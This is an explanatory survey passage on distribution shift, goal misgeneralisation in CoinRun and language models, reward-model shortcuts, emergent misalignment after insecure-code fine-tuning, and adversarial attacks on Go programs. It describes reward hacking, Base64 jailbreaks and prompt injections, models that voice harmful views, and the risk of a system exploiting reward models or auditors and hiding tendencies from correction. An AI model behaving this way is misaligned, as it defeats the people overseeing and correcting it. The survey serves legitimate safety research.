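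Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to do so, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 10% chance of being right then raises the expected score. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. A guess with probability p of being right is worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p)c > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

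If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The researchers want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

To follow such a rule, a model needs to be calibrated, meaning that its answers are right as often as its confidence suggests:

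P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

Pretraining encourages calibration, but later training can damage it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and that the finished version was much less well calibrated. Calibration has a practical advantage over novelty detection because researchers can measure it without seeing the training data. But a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to withhold. A model that is calibrated on one set of questions may also be poorly calibrated on another, so *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists calibration on out-of-distribution data as a separate measure.

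Abstention, or declining to answer, also produces false alarms. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested rules for abstaining on 50 questions. The rules reduced made-up answers to between 0% and 4%, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. In a second test, none of the 100 questions came with the evidence needed to answer it, so a program that refused everything would have scored 100%. As with the detector in the car, the harm from caution depends on how many ordinary questions users ask for each one the model should decline.

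Unfamiliar inputs and inputs that lead to made-up answers overlap only partly. *OODBench* (2026), a test for vision-language models that includes driving scenes, found that 34.87% of its out-of-distribution items led to hallucinations. A hallucination detector that flagged all of these out-of-distribution items would have been wrong about almost two thirds of them. It would also have missed questions like the one about Kalai's birthday.

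### From kinds of shift to safety problems

Liu and colleagues tried to replace loose comparisons between distribution shift and AI safety with formal ones. They matched each kind of shift with particular safety problems and distinguished two kinds of connection. In the first, a method for handling the shift also serves a safety goal. In the second, the shift and the safety problem have nearly the same definition.

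A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may be shown a monkey. To handle such missing categories, it needs some measure of its own uncertainty, which abstention also requires. Liu and colleagues point out that some methods avoid choosing a threshold by training a second classifier to separate known categories from unknown ones.

Liu and colleagues' comparison with backdoors is also precise. In poisoned training data, a trigger such as a small sticker always appears with the attacker's chosen label, though it has no real connection to the correct one. The trigger is therefore a spurious correlation that somebody planted. Methods for removing ordinary spurious correlations should then also weaken backdoors, and backdoor defenses should weaken ordinary spurious correlations. Experiments could test this, but Liu and colleagues found only a few studies that had explored the connection.

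The comparison with alignment is looser, because Liu and colleagues treat a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature as a learned goal that differs from the intended one, an idea researchers developed mainly for systems that act. Their language model example is more concrete. A model trained mostly on multiple-choice questions about safety may learn to recognise the style of a safe answer, and then answer open-ended questions unsafely. Researchers can test for this by changing the format of the questions but not the subject.

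The paper is a survey, and problems with similar definitions may still need different solutions. Its definitions also assume that each input has a right label, but many chatbot requests don't have one.

### A prediction or an excuse?

Calling an input "out of distribution" is a testable claim when researchers specify, before they see the model's answer, which data they are comparing it with and how it differs. In 2023 Alexander Wei and colleagues reasoned that safety training covered a much narrower range of text than pretraining. They expected a capable model to comply with harmful requests written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, because it had learned to read Base64 in pretraining but had not learned to refuse requests written in it. The attack worked on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not follow complicated requests in Base64. The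 theory explains both results, whereas a general claim that strange inputs cause failures would have predicted trouble for both models.

The concept of distribution shift also applies to events after a model's training data ends, and to products with a narrow purpose. A bank with a customer chatbot, for example, has records of the usual questions and can measure how much a new one differs from them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that further training a language model on such familiar data can make it better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

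In other cases people apply the term only after something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues propose a better, stage-by-stage definition, which counts an input as out of distribution if it is unlikely, in some specified sense, at any relevant stage. But outsiders usually can't check any of the stages for a commercial model, and someone who picks the stage and the sense after a failure can make almost any failure fit. Wang and colleagues also give long multiplication as an example, although the web is full of arithmetic and the difficulty is more plausibly in computing the answer than in recognising the question.

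Jailbreaks show the same ambiguity. *At the Edge of Understanding* treats them as out-of-distribution input, which is reasonable for a request in Base64. But Nasr and colleagues found that many successful prompt injections read like ordinary office instructions. A detector that looked for strange text would miss these. If researchers call them out of distribution only because they worked, the term doesn't help predict which instruction will work next.

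## How did learning the wrong feature come to explain learning the wrong goal?

A chest X-ray classifier that has learned to recognise the hospital can only give a wrong label, but a system that acts can do more harm with a wrong feature, because it may use all its skill to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. They had discussed the possibility informally since at least 2016, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) first demonstrated it in deep networks trained by reinforcement learning. The paper defined it as a kind of out-of-distribution failure and compared it with the shortcuts that vision researchers had found in classifiers.

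### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play from pixels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

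The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. The reward was always correct, but "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned it equally in training because both led to the same spot. As with the COVID-19 detectors, whose positive X-rays all came from one collection, nothing in the training data favored the intended rule over an easier one.

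In CoinRun, the agent missed the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. A maze experiment was less encouraging. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

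It can also be hard to say which wrong goal an agent has learned. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, and it kept going right on all 114 occasions. But the agent also had a critic, a part that estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them.

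### Losing a skill, or keeping it with the wrong goal

Most earlier work on distribution shift measured only whether a system still performed well. Langosco and colleagues distinguished two ways it can fail. An agent may lose its skill and get stuck in an unfamiliar level, or it may keep its skill but use it for the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did. They thought the second failure might be more dangerous, because a competent system can bring about arbitrarily bad results rather than just accidents.

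To make the difference precise, they compared two explanations of an agent's path τ. Either the agent was pursuing some reward R, or it was a "device" that followed a fixed rule d without pursuing anything:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · prior(R), summed over possible rewards
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · prior(d), summed over possible rules

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting but p_agent is, on average, the larger of the two. Langosco and colleagues computed both sums in a small grid world. An agent that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as an agent that found the new position. An agent that had memorised a route and got stuck had a probability of about 0.07. The researchers acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so it offers no practical test for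 a chatbot.

They also thought that skill and goal were hard to separate in a classifier, and cited the dispute over whether adversarial examples are "bugs" or "features". A network that relies on patterns people can't see could be bad at seeing, or good at a task nobody meant to set. An agent's behaviour gives more evidence about which it is, because dodging an enemy on the way to the wrong place takes skill.

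### Wrong goals outside video games

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a broader definition that does not require reinforcement learning. A model misgeneralises its goal if it could do the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits a different task that also fitted its training. "Could do" means that a better prompt or a little further training would be enough. The definition does not require the model to want anything or to have a goal represented inside it.

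In their main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. For part of the training, a bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that always used a wrong order, the agent followed it too and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck or moving at random usually earned 0 or 1, while competently following the wrong bot earned a large negative score.

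Another agent collected apples and picked up shields for protection from monsters. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had encountered levels without monsters and did not make this mistake.

Shah and colleagues also found an example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They gave it ten worked examples in its prompt. In each, the model had to ask about two unknown quantities in an arithmetic expression before answering. When they gave it "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" They described its goal as asking at least one question before answering. One could equally say that Gopher copied the format of its examples, and the word "goal" adds little. The word is more useful for the agent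 among the spheres, because that agent steered around obstacles to keep following the wrong bot.

### Which goal will a network learn?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general problem formally. If the intended goal and a substantially different one fit the training environment equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in other environments. The result does not predict which goal the agent will learn, which depends on the network's inductive biases (its tendencies to learn some rules more readily than others).

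Vision researchers had already studied such biases, for example whether networks rely more on shape or on colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, choosing colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found instead that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes, which agreed with earlier studies of image networks.

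Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of various shapes and colours, most in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that one score per object predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. After the second stage, agents also still placed some value on features they had learned to pursue in the first, even when the second goal did not include them. The agents therefore had stable preferences, but the two groups' conflicting results on shape and colour suggest that a general rule from vision is a poor substitute for testing each agent.

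Developers train language models in stages too, so Brown and Young wanted to know whether early goals persist. However, they described their mazes as a toy setting and did not test language models.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close equivalent of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them. Models were rewarded only for right answers, but the right answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

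On 135 new questions with shuffled options, a Llama model with 8 billion weights chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right. The same model trained on shuffled options got 82% right. Some models, including the larger Qwen models, were less affected.

Many models still worked out the right number but then chose A. For a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, a language model that judged the reasoning put the rate at 66% of questions, while a program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer put it at only 19%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both methods showed a large increase over normal training. Like the CoinRun agent, these models kept a skill that their final choices no longer reflected.

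The habit also spread to other subjects. A smaller Qwen model went from choosing A on 27% of general knowledge questions to 77%, though the test had only 50 questions. In a single moral dilemma, it chose a harmful option 84% of the time when that option was A and never when it was B, so it had learned to prefer a position rather than harm. Further training on shuffled mathematics questions repaired the models unevenly. In two of its three training runs, the smaller Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the general knowledge questions afterwards, which a developer who tested only mathematics could miss.

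Training data can also give a model associations that compete with its instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, but was drawn off course by objects that looked like goals and had no use in the task. The researchers suggested that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a game that rewarded agents for opening chests. Agents trained on levels with few keys collected far more than they could use when keys were plentiful. The explanation for the language model's behaviour remains a conjecture, because nobody knows which training texts were responsible.

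### Testing requirements that training left out

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, went further and proposed treating alignment itself as a problem of generalisation. They began with a cow detector that had learned to rely on grass and failed on cows standing on sand. They then considered a car trained to imitate human drivers. One version of the car may predict ordinary driving on wide roads more accurately than another but respond worse to hazards. Because hazards are rare, the more dangerous version can still have the better average score.

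Their remedy is to replace the single average with many separate requirements, such as stopping at stop signs and avoiding hazards. Each requirement t has its own data, its own loss and a threshold τ for acceptable performance. The aim is to minimise

P(mean loss on requirement t > τ_t), over requirements drawn at random

Once a car imitates ordinary driving well enough, imitating it better can't make up for hitting pedestrians. Developers also keep some requirements out of training, much as ImageNet's organisers withheld test labels, and check whether the system still meets them.

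Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proved how many new requirements such a check needs. They measured failure by the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, their simplest method of estimating the gap between training and new requirements needs

N = 8 · ln(4/0.05) / 0.1² ≈ 3,506

new requirements, with ten examples of each. The guarantee holds only if developers draw the requirements at random from a collection that represents what they really want. For CoinRun, somebody would have to think of including levels with the coin in other places. The theory can measure how well a system generalises across a list of requirements, but it can't supply the list.

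### The reward model as a classifier

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers or users give a system a goal that imperfectly matches the one they intend. A reward model can combine the two problems, because it is a classifier and any shortcut it learns becomes part of the goal for the system trained with it.

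The usual formula for human preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score r:

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Developers train the reward model to give high probabilities to the choices people actually made. Suppose that people chose the longer answer in 70% of comparisons, perhaps because longer answers were often more complete, and that the reward model sees only length. It does best by giving the longer answer a bonus b that satisfies

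1 / (1 + exp(−b)) = 0.7, so b = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

This model picks the right answer 70% of the time, but it is wrong in every comparison where people preferred the shorter answer.

The language model then trains to raise this score. Developers usually subtract a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the original model's behaviour. At the optimum, the new model's probability for an answer is proportional to the original probability times exp(r/β). If the original model was equally likely to write a long or a short answer, the new odds of a long one are (0.7/0.3) raised to the power 1/β:

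| β | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

With a weak penalty, the system almost never writes short answers, even though people preferred them 30% of the time. An X-ray machine, by contrast, does not change its images in response to a pneumonia detector's output.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, took this comparison directly from research on image classification. They treated length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing with mistakes) as the same kind of shortcut as an image's background. Preference data usually lack the labels for misleading features that worst-group training and invariant prediction need, so Ye and colleagues measured the features with simple rules or another language model, and penalised the reward model when its scores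 rose or fell with them. This improved the reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar preference data. But someone still had to name the shortcuts in advance, a weakness that *DynaCF* (2026) finds in many existing fixes.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains on pairs of equally good answers. If two such answers differ in length and are recorded as a tie, training on the pair pushes the reward model toward ignoring length. In the worked example, adding as many ties as ordinary comparisons would lower the longer answer's average success from 70% to 60%, and its bonus from 0.85 to about 0.41. Since suitable ties can be scarce or expensive, the method selects those likely to reduce reliance on the shortcut most.

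### Repairs that move the problem

Repairs often look good on a fixed set of answers but can fail or make the problem worse on other data. The reward model in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gave nearly the same average score to mathematics answers of every length, with a standard deviation of 0.03. But when *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a correction for length bias to a new dataset, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for one reward model.

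Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that fixing one bias can push a language model towards another. They trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length and compared it with one trained without the penalty:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
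| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the decline. It is less certain that the model learned to earn reward through confidence instead of length. A model that has to write less may also drop its qualifications and some of its reasoning, which would produce much the same figures.

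Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects. All three can look identical on the test set and differ only in what the language model writes after training. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed had enough evidence to establish success. For 13, researchers had not measured whether the trained model's answers improved. For 12, researchers had found an improvement but had not checked whether other biases had grown. The other five showed a decline in at least one setting.

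Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a language model against the repaired reward model and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in its answers. They cite as a precedent the finding from vision research that removing one misleading cue often leads a classifier to rely on another. The idea transferred well, since it led researchers to look for side effects that the usual tests miss.

### Can a system exploit the models that help to train it?

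In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI based a general argument about alignment on this weakness. Most plans for aligning a powerful system use helper models, such as reward models, to train or check it. If every current model has exploitable errors, the main system may learn to exploit its helpers. The plan would then fail even if the main system itself could resist outside attacks.

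The risk depends on whether the main system can find a helper's errors and whether its training rewards it for doing so. FAR.AI gave its own subjective ratings:

| Way of using helpers | Ability to exploit them | Incentive to exploit them | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Human oversight with AI assistance, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
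| Imitating examples of good behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Combining copies of an imitator into a stronger system | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing a system with tests or tools that look inside it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A system that imitates examples gains little by fooling anyone, but FAR.AI thought such a system would stop improving at about human level. An auditor is safer than a reward model because its verdict doesn't directly train the system. Developers can still indirectly select for systems that fool the auditor if they keep changing the training until a system passes, just as researchers can overfit to a test set.

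In 2023, FAR.AI put the chance of solving robustness before AI transforms society at 20%, and the chance of never solving it at 35%. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if many smaller failures remained. Its main evidence was the record of image classifiers, along with attacks on language models and on Go programs that play better than people. It therefore favoured alignment methods that tolerate faults in helper systems over trying to make those systems robust.

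A critic replied online that weak robustness mainly makes training less sample-efficient, meaning that developers need more human judgements. Developers can keep updating the reward model during training. When the language model exploits an error in it, the resulting bad answers appear among those that people review, and developers train the reward model on the corrections. The reward model only has to be accurate for the kinds of answer the language model currently writes, and the penalty for moving away from the original language model keeps those answers from changing too fast. Larger models have also tended to need fewer corrections.

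This reply is stronger if each correction fixes many errors. A modest number of corrections will be enough if one correction about needless length stops the reward model from overrating all padded answers. But if each correction removes only one trick, people may have to review nearly every trick, and developers might as well drop the reward model and ask people directly. Adversarial training of image classifiers supports the pessimistic view, because it repairs many errors but leaves others. That comparison may be too pessimistic, since someone attacking an image classifier can search for any error, while a reward model faces only the answers that training happens to produce.

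The reply also depends on people being able to recognise a bad answer. They can usually see padding, but they may not notice that a confident answer is wrong, and the problem grows when a system does work that its reviewers can't do themselves. The two sides also disagreed about how much harm an exploited reward model does. The critic expected worse products, which companies would have good commercial reasons to fix. The other side worried that rewarding bad behaviour for a time could leave a tendency that later corrections teach the system to hide. The success of chatbots trained with reward models supports the critic for present tasks, but it is weak evidence about tasks that people can't check.

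### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, whereas the comparison with image classifiers suggests that a model trained on a misleading pattern will misbehave when it meets that pattern. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect, which the team first reported in 2025. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, for example saying that AI should enslave people or suggesting a hitman to someone tired of her husband. The original model gave no misaligned answers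 to these questions. With GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They distinguished it from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful behaviour was diffuse and did not serve any one goal. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict it in a survey registered in advance.

In one control experiment, the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Training on the same code then did not make the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues concluded that the examples' implied intent mattered as well as their content. A model could fit the original examples, which lacked that request, by learning "write insecure code" or by learning something closer to "be an assistant that harms its users".

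Researchers have taught a model the narrow rule alone. According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a penalty for changing behaviour in other subjects produced a model that gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Without the penalty, training favoured the broad rule. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that the broad rule fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbances.

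Part of the vision account still holds, because in both cases several rules fitted the data and the network learned the easiest one. The mistake was to expect the easy rule to be narrow. For an X-ray network it was a local clue such as a metal marker, but a language model has already learned from human writing what harmful characters are like, so its easy rule can be to act like one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives direct evidence for this. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before the harmful training and were shared across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and strengthening them in a model without the harmful training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and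 colleagues, 2026) also shows that a model's internal activity before harmful training can be used to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards.

Narrow cues still matter to some extent. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked the model to reply in text formatted as Python code, which resembled its training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and adding training instructions that ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn it as its default. With each remedy, a model could look safe in ordinary tests but still be broadly misaligned when the prompt contained a cue from the harmful training. A cue can therefore affect when a model misbehaves without limiting the kinds of misbehaviour that follow.

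The exact rates are less reliable than the contrast between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability. It also describes the reason for such broad effects as contested. A more lenient or stricter judge could change the 20% that Betley and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, but would not easily explain why similar training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had asked for, did not produce the same behaviour.

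## Do larger models outgrow the failures seen in vision?

The failures of image classifiers suggested two opposite predictions about later systems. One was that brittleness is built into neural networks, so larger ones would do better on typical inputs but stay easy to break. The other was that weak models are brittle because they understand little and rely on crude clues, so the problem would fade as models improved. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, safety researchers had often assumed that capable, general systems would become robust without special effort. FAR.AI doubted this, but thought it possible that current systems give only "a facsimile of intelligence" and that truly intelligent ones would lose most of these flaws.

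Larger models and more data have had different effects on the failures caused by unfamiliar photographs, misleading textures and deliberate attacks. Both predictions miss this difference because they treat brittleness as a single property.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar photographs

Suppose that one classifier gets 80% of ordinary test images right and 75% of images from a new source, while another gets 90% and 76%. The other classifier does slightly better on the new images, but it loses 14 points where the first loses only 5. In order to separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

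ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy of a typical model with the same standard accuracy. If typical models with 80% on the standard test get 68% on the shifted one, and models with 90% get 80%, the two classifiers above have effective robustness of +7 and −4 points.

Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet in the usual way, from AlexNet onwards. One of their shifted tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by nearly the same procedure as the original test set. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on ImageNetV2 against its accuracy on the original test set, using a scale that stretches values near 0% and 100%, and the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The fit was nearly as good for ObjectNet, which shows everyday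 objects at odd angles and against random backgrounds.

Better classifiers made fewer mistakes on unfamiliar photographs, by a predictable amount. But almost none did better than predicted, although people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The full study covered 204 models, 86 of which used a method meant to improve robustness. Methods that helped with artificial noise or attacks rarely helped with new photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which put some of the most accurate models one or two percentage points above the prediction. Even that was unreliable, since one network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below it.

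### What CLIP changed

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million images from the web with the text that accompanied them. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with a short description of each category and picks the closest match, so it can classify ImageNet images without having trained on ImageNet's labels.

CLIP models did much better on shifted images than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. A standard network, ResNet-101, made five times as many mistakes on seven natural shifts as on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy. The researchers then fit a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training labels. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, a gain they compared to about three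 years of progress in the field. Average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly, with a drop of 4.7 points on art and other renditions. Only ImageNetV2, the test most like the original, showed a clear gain. Much of the accuracy a model gains by training on ImageNet may therefore come from learning patterns specific to that dataset.

CLIP differed from older classifiers in so many ways that the cause of its robustness was unclear. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their variety, the captions, the use of text descriptions at test time, and the matching task itself. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP model on those. The model was about as robust as older classifiers of similar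 accuracy, so captions and matching had added almost nothing. They also trained a model without a language model on 15 million Flickr images that were more varied than ImageNet's, and it performed about as well as CLIP did on the same images. Earlier work had shown that randomly discarding training images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which ruled out the number of images and left their variety as the remaining explanation. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs are not robust.

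### General features, or familiar pictures?

Varied training data could help a model by teaching it more general features, or by including the kinds of image that were meant to be absent from training so that the test would be fair. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested these explanations by removing training images that closely resembled the test images. Accuracy hardly fell, which seemed to favour general features.

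A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, pointed out that removing near-copies of particular sketches leaves plenty of other sketches. At least 6.4% of the cleaned dataset, or about 12 million images, still consisted of drawings, paintings and similar renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set, or about 5,000 images. They trained a program to tell photographs from renditions, used it to select 57 million photographs, and trained CLIP on those alone. The new model did noticeably worse on renditions, and they concluded that training on web data creates an "illusion" of generalisation.

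The distinction matters a great deal for predicting what a model will do with something new, though hardly at all for someone who only wants sketches recognised. The same problem affects the older benchmark of blurred, noisy and foggy images, because blurred and noisy images are common on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. They compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who made 11,400 judgements in a laboratory. People had beaten the models in earlier studies of this kind, but here the best models matched or outperformed the best people.

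This result is evidence against the idea that large models only recognise what they have already seen. But Li and colleagues deliberately included distortions that people find hard, and showed people each picture for only 2.5 seconds. Models also varied far more on the new distortions than on the old ones, so a good score on the old benchmark was a poor predictor of performance on the new distortions.

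The pessimistic prediction was largely wrong for natural shift, though size alone did not solve the problem. A language model trained on much of the web should handle many changes of style and subject that would have made a narrow classifier fail. Its developers will still find it hard to tell how well it would handle a change that the web does not contain.

### Texture against shape

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ImageNet classifiers recognise objects in the way people do. They made pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant, and counted how often an observer followed the outline:

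shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so only about 22% of the time, so it usually labeled the picture an elephant. Texture alone was enough to predict many of ImageNet's labels, so the network had learned to use it as a shortcut. When the researchers trained the same network on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, its shape bias rose to about 81%.

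In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision model with 22 billion weights. Most earlier models had scored between 20% and 30%. Nobody had repainted ViT-22B's training images, which suggests that larger models may outgrow this failure, but it is difficult to credit size alone because ViT-22B also had a different design from ResNet-50 and far more training data. The right data had already produced most of the same improvement in ResNet-50, which has only about 25 million weights.

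A model can share people's preference for shape and still be easy to attack. For example, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, outside natural distribution shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard classifiers.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a severe test of the idea that capability brings robustness. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, so it was trained entirely to cope with an opponent. It also searches ahead before each move. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined.

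In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but could not see the weights.

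The first successful opponent that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won only when KataGo used little or no search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points under the computer rules used. Training this opponent took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained a new opponent. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring, because KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late.

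This opponent used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is already well above human level, and 95.7% against the version with the passing rule, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website that displays the games. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, the opponent still won 72%. It lost to human amateurs, so it was beating KataGo by exploiting a particular blind spot rather than by being better at Go. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

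### Three attempts to repair Go programs

Go should be easier to defend than images or text. The attacker can only place a stone or pass, nobody disputes who won, and a player gives up nothing in principle by becoming harder to exploit. People also find the ring attack easy to understand and avoid. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each one:

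| Defended program | Visits per move | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on hand-made attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same program | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with further attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against new attackers | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 42% |
| A program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

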